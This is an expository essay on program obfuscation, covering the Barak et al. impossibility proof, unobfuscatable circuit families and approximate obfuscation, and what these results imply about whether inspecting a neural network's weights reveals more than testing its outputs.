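# Program Obfuscation and Whether Inspecting a Network's Weights Reveals More Than Testing It

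## What inspecting a program could add to testing it

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it still computes the same thing but its code is hard to understand. Programmers have long done this by hand to protect software from copying. Since about 2000, cryptographers have also treated it as a mathematical problem, based on comparing two ways of learning about a program. A tester has black-box access, and can only choose inputs and see the outputs. An inspector has white-box access, which means having the program's full description. For a neural network, that description consists of the architecture (which units feed into which) and the weights (the numbers set during training). Customers have black-box access to a model that a company offers only through a website, and they gain white-box access if the company publishes the weights.

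### A program with one password

A program might accept a 40-bit string and output 1 if the string is a secret password and 0 otherwise. There are 2⁴⁰ possible strings, about 1.1 trillion, and each failed query rules out only one, so finding the password takes about 2⁴⁰ queries in the worst case and half that on average. At a thousand queries a second, trying every string would take about 35 years. A tester who stops after a million random queries has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of having seen a 1, and will probably report that the program always outputs 0.

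Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) recall in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* that even a clever or randomized method, if it only makes queries, needs a number of steps proportional to 2ⁿ to tell whether a function of n bits ever outputs 1. A quantum computer would reduce this to about the square root, which for 40 bits is still about a million steps.

If the programmer wrote the code plainly, someone who reads it finds a line that compares the input with a constant, which is the password. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) bases its central proof on a closely related program, which outputs a second secret string if it receives the first, and outputs a row of zeros otherwise.

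### Saved computation and extra information

A tester with unlimited time can try all 2⁴⁰ strings and record the answers in a table, one bit for each, which would fill about 137 gigabytes. The table gives the program's output on every input. Impagliazzo and colleagues add that from the complete table of an n-bit function, the tester can build a program of size about 2ⁿ and run on it any analysis of the function that an inspector would have run on the original. Enough queries can therefore reveal any property of the function that the code reveals, where a property of the function is a fact that the complete input-output table determines, regardless of which code computes it. For these properties, inspecting the code only saves computation, but a saving of 35 years, or of 35 billion, can determine whether anyone ever finds the answer.

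*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) makes the same distinction for ciphers. An unconditionally secure cipher withstands an attacker with unlimited computing power. With a computationally secure cipher, the intercepted message contains enough information to determine both the text and the key, but working them out would take too much computation. The password behind the query box has only this computational protection.

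Some facts about a program do not appear in its table of inputs and outputs. Barak and colleagues imagine a seller, Alice, who has discovered a faster way to factor integers. She wants to sell a program that uses this method as a subroutine to break the RSA cipher, without revealing the method. The table would be the same whichever factoring method the program used, so even a tester with unlimited time could not tell from it which one Alice chose. Which data trained a neural network can be a fact of this kind. Networks with different weights can compute the same function; exchanging two hidden units along with their connections, for example, changes the weights but not the function. Two training sets might lead to such networks, and then no output on any input would distinguish them, though the weights might.

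Whether a network ever behaves badly on some rare input is a property of the function it computes, so inspecting the weights can at best find the answer sooner than testing would. But the weights may also contain evidence that no amount of testing would supply, about why the network behaves that way, what intermediate steps it takes, and where it learned the behavior. They might not contain this evidence, because Alice can rewrite the program before she sells it.

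### The cryptographers' vocabulary

A circuit is a program in the form of a fixed network of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT), with inputs of fixed length. The password program can be written as a small circuit, with a NOT gate on each input wire where the password has a 0 and 39 two-input AND gates joining all forty wires. The circuit outputs 1 only when every wire entering the AND gates carries a 1, which happens for the password and no other input. It has at most 79 gates, and anyone who looks at the wiring can read the password from the positions of the NOT gates.

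Oracle access is another name for black-box access. A cash machine gives its users oracle access to its PIN check, because they can type four digits and learn whether the machine accepts them. Formal definitions usually also give the tester an upper limit on the program's size, so the tester can, as Impagliazzo and colleagues put it, "see how large the box is" but not look into it.

An efficient procedure is one whose running time stays below some polynomial in the size of its input or of the program under study. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers is efficient because it takes about n² steps, while searching all n-bit passwords is inefficient because it takes 2ⁿ. The definition concerns how running time grows, so no single length makes a search efficient or inefficient. Forty bits is more a convenient illustration than a safe choice, since an attacker who has a copy of the program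 and can run it a hundred million times a second can try all 2⁴⁰ inputs in about three hours. No machine will get through the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs that are possible at 128 bits.

A quantity is negligible if it eventually falls below one over any polynomial and stays there. If a tester makes n³ different guesses at an n-bit password, the chance of success is n³/2ⁿ, which is negligible. It is about 6 in 100 million for n = 40 and about 4 in 10¹⁹ for n = 80. A chance of 1/n¹⁰ is also small but not negligible, because a tester who repeats the attempt n¹⁰ times will probably succeed, and that many attempts still counts as efficient.

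A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Diffie and Hellman's example raises a fixed number to the power X and takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime. For a 200-bit prime, this takes at most 400 multiplications, but recovering X from the remainder would have taken about 10³⁰ operations by the best method they knew. Faster methods have since been found, so users now choose much longer primes. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

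Diffie and Hellman also describe using such a function in a login program, an idea they credit to R. M. Needham. The computer stores f(password) instead of the password. When somebody types a string, the computer applies f and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who copies this program finds f and f(password) but still has to invert f to get the password. If f sends no other string to the same value, this program gives the same output on every input as the plain program that contains the password. Anyone who inspects the plain program can read the password, but inspecting the version with f does not reveal it if it is long and random. A 40-bit password is too short, because the thief can apply f to every candidate. How much inspection adds to testing therefore depends on how the program is written as well as on what it computes.

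A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and no efficient tester without the key can distinguish it from a random function with more than negligible advantage. The widely used cipher AES is believed to be one. When AES encrypts different 128-bit blocks under a fixed secret key, the outputs look random, and a tester who has seen a million of them still can't usefully predict the next. An inspector who finds the key in the code can compute every output in advance.

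### Neural networks as circuits

Most theorems in this field are about circuits, and they bear on neural networks because a network running on a real computer is a circuit. Textbooks treat the weights and signals as real numbers, but a chip represents each as a string of, say, 8 or 16 bits and uses logic gates to operate on them. *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks* (Constantinides, 2019) separates the two steps hardware designers take to turn a network into a circuit. They first round the real-valued network to finite precision, which changes the function slightly. Design software then replaces each operation with gates, and the resulting circuit computes exactly what the finite-precision network computes. The paper shows the circuit for a small network of two-input neurons at 4-bit precision, an irregular tangle of one- and two-input gates in which the original network is hard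 to recognise.

*Fast quadrature of neural networks via #SAT* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2026) gives the translation with a gate count, for networks whose weights are fractions and whose units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying each layer's weights by a common denominator makes every intermediate value an integer over a known denominator, so no rounding occurs. If the integers fit in B bits, an addition takes a number of gates proportional to B. Multiplying by a fixed weight means adding shifted copies of the input (multiplying by 5, which is 101 in binary, means adding the number to a copy of itself shifted two places), so a weight of p bits takes about p times B gates. ReLU takes few gates because the circuit only has to check the sign bit and set all bits to zero if it is 1. The size of the whole circuit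 grows roughly as the number of nonzero weights times p times B, so a method that is efficient for circuits is also efficient for networks.

The same holds for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) cites proofs that constant-depth circuits can simulate a transformer if the length of its internal numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. These circuits use threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are 1. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) models transformers as Boolean circuits to study which design choices affect what they can compute. The Toronto startup Taalas builds AI models as physical circuits by hardwiring them into the logic of a chip. Lilly (2026) reported in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI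 Models Straight Into Silicon* that AMD bought the company in August 2026.

Any circuit can also be translated into a neural network. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) does this by replacing each gate of up to three inputs with a subnetwork of constant size, so the network is not much larger than the circuit. The password program needs only one neuron. Its weight is +1 on each input bit where the password has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and its bias is one minus the number of ones in the password. After ReLU, the neuron outputs 1 on the password and 0 on everything else. Anyone who inspects the weights can read the password from their signs.

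So every strange circuit that a cryptographer constructs exists as a set of weights, but the equivalence between circuits and networks gives no reason to think that training would ever arrive at those weights. A theorem that *some* circuit has a property implies that *some* network has it too, though it may have little to do with the networks people train.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

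A much older result seems at first to settle the value of reading code. Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, from the text of an arbitrary program, any non-trivial property of the function the program computes. Non-trivial means only that some programs have the property and others lack it. The argument is short. Suppose that a program which never halts lacks the property, and that some program G has it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, write a new program that first runs M on w, throws the result away, and then behaves like G. If M halts, the new program computes what G computes and has the property. If M runs forever, so does the new program, on every input, and it lacks the property. A method for deciding the property would thus decide whether M halts, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible. (If the never-halting program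 has the property, run the argument on its opposite.)

Impagliazzo and colleagues distinguish two readings of this theorem. The first is that the only thing anybody can do with a program is run it. The second is that halting is the easiest non-trivial property to decide, because a method for deciding any other such property could also be used to decide halting. The proof establishes the second reading directly. The first is an interpretation, and computability theory supports it only in part. Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and separately Ceitin, showed that for programs that halt on every input, a machine that can decide a property of the function from the code can also decide it by running the program. Friedberg then found properties of the same programs for which the code does help, if the machine only has to confirm that a program has the property and may run forever when it doesn't.

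In *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) showed that, in a broad range of settings, the only extra help a program gives is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for the function. The program's own length is such a bound. Complexity theorists give their testers similar information when they reveal the size of the box. Hoyrup and Rojas also constructed a more exotic setting in which the program gives more than that. But these results assume machines with unlimited time, so they don't cover the password example, which was only about time.

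Rice's theorem itself also does not apply to a circuit, or to a neural network with inputs of bounded length. A circuit always halts and its table is finite, so brute force can decide every property of it. The remaining question is how much computation this takes. Simply adding "efficiently" to Rice's theorem, so that it says no non-trivial property can be decided efficiently, makes it false. Barak and colleagues give the counterexample of whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input, which is a non-trivial property that anyone can decide by running the circuit once. Because this test takes only one query and no access to the code, the two readings survive in altered form. "All one can do is run it" becomes the conjecture, now known as the Black-Box Hypothesis, that efficient inspectors can decide nothing about a function that efficient testers could not. In the other reading, the halting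 problem is replaced by satisfiability, the question of whether a circuit outputs 1 on any input.

### The one-way compiler

In 1976, Diffie and Hellman suggested making programs even harder to read on purpose and putting that difficulty to use. They wanted a public-key cipher, in which anyone may know the enciphering procedure E but cannot feasibly work out the deciphering procedure D from it. They had no practical example. Their illustration with n-by-n matrices was, by their own account, useless, because undoing the encryption took only about n times as long as performing it. They then drew on the common experience of struggling to understand somebody else's machine-language program. They proposed taking a readable program for E, adding unneeded variables and statements, and translating it into machine language that nobody can follow. They called the tool for this a "one-way compiler",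 since it must be feasible to run but infeasible to reverse.

They required E to be complicated enough that nobody could identify it from input-output pairs. No compiler can hide what someone can learn from queries, so the most one could ask is that nothing more can be learned from the code. Barak and colleagues later formalized this requirement as virtual black-box obfuscation and proved that no general-purpose compiler can meet it.

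This work and related research have produced four views on what inspection adds to testing. The first is that inspection provably reveals more, because some programs have a secret that an efficient inspector can extract from any equivalent version of the code but no efficient tester can find. Others expect that code rarely helps anyone determine what a function does, as opposed to how it was written, beyond what queries and the program's size already allow. A third view, supported by work on weaker kinds of obfuscation, is that a compiler can hide a program's form, so that two equally large programs for the same function become impossible to tell apart efficiently. Finally, some neural network researchers hold that an estimate of a network's behaviour deduced from its weights can be more accurate than one obtained by sampling its outputs with the same amount of computation.

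## The proof that some programs reveal more than their outputs

The view that inspection provably reveals more than testing rests on a theorem about Diffie and Hellman's one-way compiler, which is meant to hide a program's workings. Barak and colleagues presented the theorem at a conference in 2001 and published the journal version in 2012. They found programs for which such a compiler can hide nothing. Anyone who has working code for one of these programs, however garbled, can recover the original source, while someone who can only query the program can't guess even one particular bit of the source noticeably better than chance.

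Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi had already shown in 1998 that some cryptographic protocols are secure when the participants can only query a random function, but insecure when it is replaced by any explicit function whose description they hold. Their result concerned whole protocols, while the 2001 theorem is about what one person can learn from one program.

### What a perfect obfuscator would have to do

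Barak and colleagues define an obfuscator as a compiler O, which may make random choices, that turns a program P into a new program O(P). Two of the definition's three conditions don't concern secrecy. O(P) must give the same output as P on every input, and it may be at most polynomially longer and slower than P. A compiler that returns P unchanged meets both. Without the limit on length, a compiler could output a circuit's complete input-output table as the new program. The table would reveal nothing about how the original was written, but for 128-bit inputs it would be too large to store.

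The remaining condition, the virtual black-box property, is that the code reveals nothing beyond what queries would. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) illustrates this with a credit card number. If a program outputs its programmer's card number when someone enters 0, no compiler can keep the number secret, because anyone can enter 0. If the number appears only in a comment, which has no effect on the output, the compiled program should not reveal it.

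To make this exact, the definition compares two efficient algorithms. The inspector, A, receives the code O(P) and outputs one bit. The simulator, S, never receives the code. It can query P, it knows how long P is, and its task is to output 1 about as often as A does. The property holds if for every A there is an S such that, for every program P,

| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ(|P|) = 1] | ≤ μ(|P|),

where |P| is the length of P, the superscript means that S can query P, and μ is a negligible function. The order of "every" and "there is" matters here. Whoever designs the simulator may know exactly how the inspector works and may tailor S to it, but the same S then has to cope with all programs. If there is such an S, the code gave A no real advantage, since queries would have produced the same answer just as often.

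A compiler with this property would have been very useful. Barak describes an employee going on holiday who wants a colleague to read incoming encrypted emails about one project. The employee could write a program that contains the secret key, decrypts any email, and shows the text only if it mentions the project. Without obfuscation, anyone who opened the program file could find the key. With virtual black-box obfuscation, the colleague could run the program on every email and learn nothing about the key beyond what the outputs revealed.

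### Why one hidden bit is enough

An inspector could try to learn more than one bit about P, and Barak and colleagues consider four versions of the requirement. In the strongest, the inspector may output anything, and the simulator must produce something that no efficient test can distinguish from it. In the next strongest, the inspector tries to output something that has a given relation to P, such as a second program that agrees with P on most inputs. A weaker version covers only inspectors that compute some fixed function of P, and the weakest covers only those that decide a yes-or-no fact about P.

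The two strongest versions fail because an inspector can output the code it received. To match that, the simulator would have to produce a working copy of P from queries alone, and no efficient algorithm can do this if P computes a pseudorandom function. This hardly counts as a leak, because the customer was supposed to get a working program. The yes-or-no version avoids the problem because one bit is too short to encode a program. It requires only that if queries can't answer a yes-or-no question about a program, the code shouldn't answer it either, which is about the least an obfuscator could offer.

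Barak and colleagues point out that a compiler meeting only this demand would be too weak for many of the uses people had in mind. That weakness is an advantage in an impossibility proof, because if no compiler can meet the weakest demand, none can meet the three stronger ones.

### Two programs and a hidden pair of strings

The proof begins with two programs that contain the same two random strings, α and β, each k bits long. Program C is almost the password program. It outputs β if the input is α, and k zeros otherwise. Program D takes the text of another program, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise. Both programs are short, since each needs only the two strings and a few lines of instructions.

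An inspector who has the code of both programs can give C to D as input. D runs C on α, gets β, and outputs 1 every time. Obfuscation doesn't prevent this, even if it makes both programs unreadable, because the compiler has to preserve what each program computes. The obfuscated C still outputs β on α, and the obfuscated D still outputs 1 on every program that maps α to β, including the obfuscated C.

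A tester can query both programs but has no text of C to give to D. Take k = 40 and a million queries to each. A query to C returns something other than zeros only if the string happens to be α, which has a chance of one in 2⁴⁰. A query to D is a program written by the tester, and whatever it outputs on α, the chance that this equals the random string β is also one in 2⁴⁰. As long as every answer is zero, the tester gains nothing by choosing queries one at a time rather than writing down all two million beforehand. The total chance of getting a nonzero answer is therefore at most 2,000,000/2⁴⁰, or about 1.8 in a million. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, a set of university lecture slides (Block, 2026), gives the matching general bound of 2q/2ᵏ for q queries to a closely related program. With k = 128, the chance for the same two million queries would be about 6 in 10³³.

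To contradict the definition, the proof also needs a case in which the inspector outputs a different bit. Let Z be a program that outputs k zeros on every input, and suppose the inspector and the tester sometimes receive Z in place of C. The inspector again runs D on the first program.

| | C and D | Z and D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the inspector outputs 1 | 1 | 1 in 2⁴⁰ (only if β is all zeros) |
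| Chance that the tester outputs 1 | some number p | within about 2 in a million of p |

The tester is nearly as likely to output 1 in one case as in the other, because C and Z give the same answers unless the tester happens to try α. To match the inspector, a simulator would have to output 1 almost always in the first case and almost never in the second. No single probability p is close to both. Even the best compromise, p = 1/2, is off by about one half in each case, and the definition allows only a negligible error.

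The program that D receives might run forever, so D must stop and output 0 if the program hasn't finished after a fixed number of steps. A compiled version of C can take at most polynomially longer than C itself, so the designer of D can set this limit high enough for any version the compiler is allowed to produce to finish.

### Joining the two into one

So far this shows only that nobody can safely hand out two compiled programs that contain the same secrets, and the definition covers only single programs. Barak and colleagues therefore join C and D into a single program F, which takes one extra bit. If the bit is 0, F treats the rest of the input as C would, and if it is 1, as D would. Querying F is the same as querying C and D separately. But anyone with code for F can fix the extra bit at 0 to get a program for C, fix it at 1 to get a program for D, and run D's program on C's. Joining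 Z and D in the same way gives the program to compare with F, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Therefore no virtual black-box obfuscator for general programs exists, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption.

Block has a more compact version with three secrets, α, β and γ. The program outputs β on input α. It outputs γ on any input that is itself a program mapping α to β, and an error symbol on everything else. An inspector runs the program on its own code. Since the code maps α to β, the output is γ. Block calls this a "diagonalization trick", after the family of arguments in which a program receives its own text as input, including Turing's proof about the halting problem.

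### Why circuits are harder

A general program can take an input of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, and so does a neural network with inputs of bounded length. This blocks the last step. Suppose the D half of F can accept descriptions of up to a million bits. F then has more than a million input wires, and its own description, which has to mention all of them, is longer than a million bits. When the inspector fixes the extra bit at 0, the result is a circuit for C that is still about as large as F, because the inspector may be unable to tell which gates in the garbled code serve only D. That circuit is too large to feed into D. Giving D two million wires makes F larger again, and the obfuscator may enlarge it further. Two separate circuits don't have this problem because C's size doesn't depend on D's, so the designer can work out how large a compiled C might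 become and give D enough wires.

Barak and colleagues get around this by letting D test C without ever taking in the whole of it. They replace D with a circuit that contains a secret encryption key and answers three types of request:

- Given a number i, it outputs an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate, and outputs an encryption of the result.
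- Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and, if they spell β, outputs α. Otherwise it outputs zeros.

The inspector first asks for the k encrypted bits of α, then works through the circuit for C gate by gate, in the order the signals flow. At each gate, the inspector looks up which two wires enter it and sends D their encrypted values and the gate's type. D returns the encrypted value of the output wire. At the end, the inspector has an encryption of C's output on α, which is β, without having seen either string. The inspector sends this encryption to D, which returns α unencrypted.

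If the compiled circuit has a million gates and k is 40, the procedure takes 40 requests for the bits of α, about a million for the gates, and one final request. Each gate request contains two encrypted bits and the four bits of a truth table, so the number of wires D needs no longer depends on the length of C's description. Once the inspector has a candidate for α, running the first circuit on it gives β if that circuit is C and zeros if it is Z.

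To encrypt a bit, the scheme picks a random string r, uses the key to compute a pseudorandom bit from r, and outputs r together with the exclusive-or of the two bits (which flips the original bit whenever the pseudorandom one is 1). Anyone with the key can recompute the pseudorandom bit and undo the flip. To anyone else, the encrypted bit looks random. D is a circuit that can't make random choices, so it derives r from the request with a second pseudorandom function. Pseudorandom functions can be built from any one-way function, which is why the proof for circuits assumes that one-way functions exist.

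A tester can make all the same requests, obtaining the encrypted bits of α and even running circuits on them under encryption, but has no circuit that computes C. Barak and colleagues prove that the requests are useless without one. Since β plays no part in the first two types of request, the tester has only an exponentially small chance of ever sending D an encryption of β. The proof then replaces D's answers to the gate requests, one after another, with encryptions of 0. A tester whose behaviour changed noticeably at any replacement could be used to break the cipher. The proof next replaces the encrypted bits of α with encryptions of 0, and the same reasoning applies. Nothing the tester receives now depends on α, so the chance of naming it is one in 2ᵏ. In the original situation the chance is at most negligibly larger, and without α the tester gets only zeros from C.

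In 2001 no one knew how to build fully homomorphic encryption, a cipher that lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key. Barak recounts that Craig Gentry found the first plausible construction in 2009. With such a cipher, Block can leave out the gate requests. The circuit outputs an encryption of α on request, and the inspector uses the cipher's public operations to run the circuit's own code on it. This gives an encryption of β, and when the inspector feeds that to the circuit, it outputs a third secret. This argument is shorter than the original proof, but it assumes that fully homomorphic encryption exists, while the original needs only one-way functions.

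### Programs that no compiler can protect

The argument up to this point defeats any compiler that claims to work for all programs. Barak and colleagues go further and construct particular programs that no compiler can protect. They call these an unobfuscatable circuit ensemble, or, in plainer words, an unobfuscatable family. For each k, it is a collection of circuits together with a way to draw one at random, and it has to meet three conditions:

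- **Efficient computability.** Every circuit in the collection has a size polynomial in k, and drawing one takes polynomial time.
- **Unlearnability.** Each circuit has a secret, easy to compute from its source, that looks random to every efficient tester. If the tester can query the circuit and also receives a string that is either the secret or a random one of the same length, the tester can't tell which it is with more than negligible advantage.
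- **Reverse-engineerability.** There is one efficient algorithm that takes any circuit computing the same function and outputs the original circuit.

Their theorem states that if one-way functions exist, so does such a family. The construction joins a third circuit to C and D. On input α, this circuit outputs the source code of D and a random string γ, which is the secret. On every other input it outputs zeros. An inspector who holds any equivalent circuit splits it into its three parts and uses the first two to find α, as before. Entering α into the first part gives β, and entering it into the third gives γ and the source of D. This is all the inspector needs to write out the original circuit exactly as it was before obfuscation. The process takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the compiled code.

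The 2001 paper described the result in terms of a single hidden yes-or-no property, and later authors often cite it that way. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026), for instance, describes a predicate that one can efficiently recover from any implementation but not from oracle access. The result in the journal version is considerably stronger, since the inspector recovers all of the source and the tester can't distinguish any part of γ from random bits.

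γ is a property of the function, because it appears in the complete input-output table, in the row for α. A tester with unlimited time would find it. What the inspector gains is a saving of computation, in the sense of the password example, but here no way of rewriting the program can take the saving away. An ordinary login program can store f(password) in place of the password. There is nothing comparable to be done for a program in this family, because the inspector's method works on *every* equivalent circuit, and a compiler has to output one of them.

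For the same reason, relaxing the requirements on the compiler doesn't help. Barak and colleagues show that it fails even with unlimited running time, and even if it only has to succeed on a small (but not negligible) fraction of the family, or to hide just the first bit of γ, from one particular inspector whose method the compiler's designer knows in advance. The impossibility also extends to compilers that make occasional errors and, under stronger assumptions, to circuits of very small depth.

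A function is trivial to obfuscate if efficient queries are enough to learn it exactly. Consider a circuit that takes 40 bits and outputs the exclusive-or of some fixed subset of them. Forty queries, each with a single 1, reveal the subset. A compiler could make these queries, discard the original code, and write a new program from the answers. The new program would contain only what any tester could have found out. Inspection can therefore reveal more than testing, even after the best obfuscation, only for functions that efficient queries don't identify. Diffie and Hellman wanted to compile functions of this kind.

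### Doing without one-way functions

The proof for circuits depends on the existence of one-way functions. Barak and colleagues show that an efficient obfuscator would still be impossible if none existed, because it could be used to make a one-way function.

Take a circuit that contains a random string α and a single bit b, and outputs b on input α and 0 on everything else. Let f(α, b, r) be the compiled circuit that the obfuscator produces from it using random choices r. This function is easy to compute because the obfuscator is efficient. The compiled circuit determines b, because it outputs 1 on some input exactly when b is 1. But a tester will almost certainly never try α, so they can't guess b noticeably better than chance. By the virtual black-box property, neither can an inspector who has the compiled circuit. Inverting f would reveal b, so it must be infeasible, which makes f a one-way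 function.

If one-way functions exist, no circuit obfuscator can obfuscate the family described above. If they don't exist, there can't be an efficient obfuscator, because it could be used to build a one-way function. So there is no efficient virtual black-box obfuscator for all circuits, and this conclusion requires no assumption. The proofs that the unobfuscatable family exists and that circuit obfuscators fail even with unlimited running time still assume that one-way functions exist.

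### What the inspector does with the code

Barak and colleagues trace all of their impossibility proofs to the observation that a program is "a succinct description of the function". After a million queries, a tester has a list of a million inputs and outputs, but can't turn it into a program for C without α. The inspector has a string that computes C on every input and is short enough to give to another program, which can then run C on an input that the inspector doesn't know. In the proof, C runs on α even though α stays hidden from the inspector until the last step.

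The proof involves surprisingly little reading of code. In the version with two programs, the inspector feeds the code of C to D without reading it. In the version for circuits, the inspector looks at the wiring of C only to see which gate comes next, and uses D only through queries. The inspector never works out what any piece of the code is for. The theorem therefore shows that *having* the code can be decisive, but it doesn't support the hope that an analyst who studies garbled code, or a table of weights, will come to understand it.

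The proof does require the gates to be visible, however. Barak and colleagues show this by imagining a world with two public services. The first takes a circuit and a random string and returns a ticket that looks random. The second takes a ticket and an input and returns the output of the corresponding circuit. A compiled program then consists of a ticket and one call to the second service, much like an app that forwards every request to a company's server. In this world, efficient obfuscators for circuits exist. The inspector's gate-by-gate method fails at the call because the ticket is longer than the whole original program, and D, which is part of that program, can't have a request type wide enough to process the ticket under encryption. If the services accept only short inputs, the designer can add a request type to D for calling the services, and obfuscation is impossible again. Unlike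 a ticket holder, someone who has downloaded a network's weights can follow every multiplication and addition.

Because any circuit can be translated into a neural network of similar size, there are also networks whose weights reveal a secret that no efficient tester can find, whichever equivalent set of weights the owner publishes. But someone would have to build such a network on purpose. Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", since half of the program exists only to examine the other half. A compiler that fails on their family of programs might still protect the ones people want to distribute, such as login programs and email filters. They still concluded that the virtual black-box idea was "inherently flawed" as a goal for general-purpose compilers, and suggested weaker goals that their proof does not rule out, including indistinguishability obfuscation.

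## Which functions must leak and which can be hidden

The program in the impossibility proof has no use outside the proof, which leaves open whether practical programs must leak too. Barak and colleagues partly answered this by building the leak into ordinary cryptography. They start from any secure digital signature scheme and alter the signing program so that, for each message, it outputs the usual signature, the output of an unobfuscatable circuit on that message, and the signing key combined by exclusive-or with the circuit's secret string γ. People who check signatures ignore the last two outputs. To a tester γ looks random, so the combined string does too, and the altered scheme is as secure as the original. But anyone with working code for the signing program can recover the circuit, compute γ and obtain the key.

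They did the same for encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions. The altered schemes are also contrived, but they meet the standard definitions of security, which concern only what an attacker can learn from queries. So meeting those definitions is no evidence that the owner can safely publish the code, however well it is obfuscated.

### Programs that are only approximately right

A compiler cannot hide these functions even with unlimited computing time, but it might if it is allowed to make mistakes, since the inspector's method could fail on a circuit that is slightly wrong.

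Barak and colleagues ruled out compilers that sometimes make mistakes, provided that for every input the compiled program is right with probability at least 1 − ε over the compiler's random choices, so that no particular input is reliably wrong. They required this for every input because a program can be right on almost all inputs and still be useless. For example, a program that checks signatures outputs 0 on nearly everything, and without the signing key nobody can find an input on which it outputs 1. A program that always outputs 0 would agree with it almost everywhere but be useless for checking signatures.

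Even these rare errors defeat the original attack. The inspector sends D a request for each gate of C, so the requests depend on how the compiler wrote C. A hostile compiler could choose C from a vast number of circuits, work out which requests the inspector will send, and make D answer one of them incorrectly. D's answer to any given request would rarely be wrong, but the inspector would fail every time.

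Letting the inspector add a random string to each request fixes this, because D's answers then become freshly randomized encryptions. Each request now depends on C's wiring only through two hidden bits and a gate type. There are 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations, so the chance of a wrong answer to any one request is at most 64ε. If C has a million gates and ε is one in ten billion, the inspector fails less than 1 percent of the time.

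Barak and colleagues left open the case in which the compiled program is wrong on some fraction of inputs, and on the same inputs every time. Their own family of functions can't settle this case, because C and the all-zero program differ on one input in 2ᵏ, as do the circuit that reveals γ and its all-zero counterpart. A compiler that may err on a tiny fraction of inputs could replace both with all-zero programs, which would remove γ from the code. Trained networks usually err in this way, getting the same inputs wrong each time because their weights are fixed after training.

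*On the impossibility of approximate obfuscation and applications to resettable cryptography* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2013) closed this gap for uniformly random inputs. It assumes that trapdoor permutations exist, which are one-way functions that reorder a set of strings and are easy to invert for anyone who knows a secret; RSA is the standard candidate. Under this assumption, there are programs that no compiler can protect, even if the compiled version only has to agree with the original on slightly more than half of all inputs. Half is the natural limit, because a program that computes one function on half of its inputs and a second function on the rest agrees with both about equally well. The paper also proves a version that assumes only one-way functions, in which the compiled program may refuse to answer almost always but must never answer wrongly. The journal version, *On Non-Black-Box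 Simulation and the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2015), describes the open question as settled.

Canetti, Kalai and Paneth (2015), in *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles*, describe a family of programs, each with a key that stays completely hidden from anyone who can only query the program. An inspector can recover the whole key from the code of any program that agrees with the original on a fraction 1/2 + ε of the inputs. Here ε may shrink as the key grows, but no faster than one over some polynomial in the key's length.

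So if a network computes one of these functions correctly on 51 percent of random inputs, its weights reveal the key. Nobody can therefore efficiently train such a network from queried outputs alone, since they could then extract the key from the weights, and queries are not enough to find it. Somebody who already knew the key would have to help build the network. The theorem measures agreement over uniformly random inputs. A network that imitates a program well on photographs or English sentences may do no better than chance on random bit strings, in which case the theorem does not apply.

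Canetti and colleagues used the same family against compilers whose output can query a public random function, an idealized version of everyday hash functions. They convert the compiled program into an ordinary one by running it on many random inputs and storing the random function's outputs. The converted program uses these stored outputs and generates random values for any new queries. It errs on a small fraction of inputs, but the theorem still applies, so access to a random function does not make general obfuscation possible.

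### Shallow circuits and shallow networks

Barak and colleagues showed that even constant-depth threshold circuits can contain such a leak, if it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. In these circuits the number of layers stays fixed as the secret gets longer, while the number of gates grows polynomially. Most of the depth of the original family comes from its encryption and its pseudorandom functions, so Barak and colleagues substituted pseudorandom functions that Moni Naor and Omer Reingold had already built from threshold gates in constant depth.

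Early artificial neurons worked like threshold gates, adding up their inputs and firing if the sum reached a threshold t. Two modern ReLU units can also do this exactly. If s is the number of inputs that are 1, then

ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t)

equals 1 when s is at least t and 0 when it is smaller. For a majority vote among five inputs, t is 3, so four votes give 2 − 1 = 1 and two votes give 0 − 0 = 0. The next layer can do the subtraction through its weights. A threshold circuit therefore becomes a ReLU network with the same number of layers and about twice as many units.

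So limiting a network's depth does not, in principle, rule out functions that must leak, though the constant depth may be more than two or three layers and the network may have to be very wide. Barak and colleagues saw little hope in restricting computational power further, because a class of circuits too weak to contain their example is also too weak for many useful cryptographic algorithms. Their theorem leaves some classes open, including constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates.

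### Inspectors with side information

In practice, an inspector usually has other information besides the code. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai argued that any useful guarantee must hold even then. Their example extends the email program that a colleague uses to read messages about one project. Suppose Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only messages about travel, and a month later a second one for messages about recruiting. Both contain the same key, so each is side information about the other. In a milder case, the side information is unrelated to Alice's key, as when Bob also has a signing program from Carol, who chose her key independently.

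The original impossibility proof follows this pattern. C alone is close to a password check, which can be hidden under suitable assumptions, but D is side information that depends on C's secrets.

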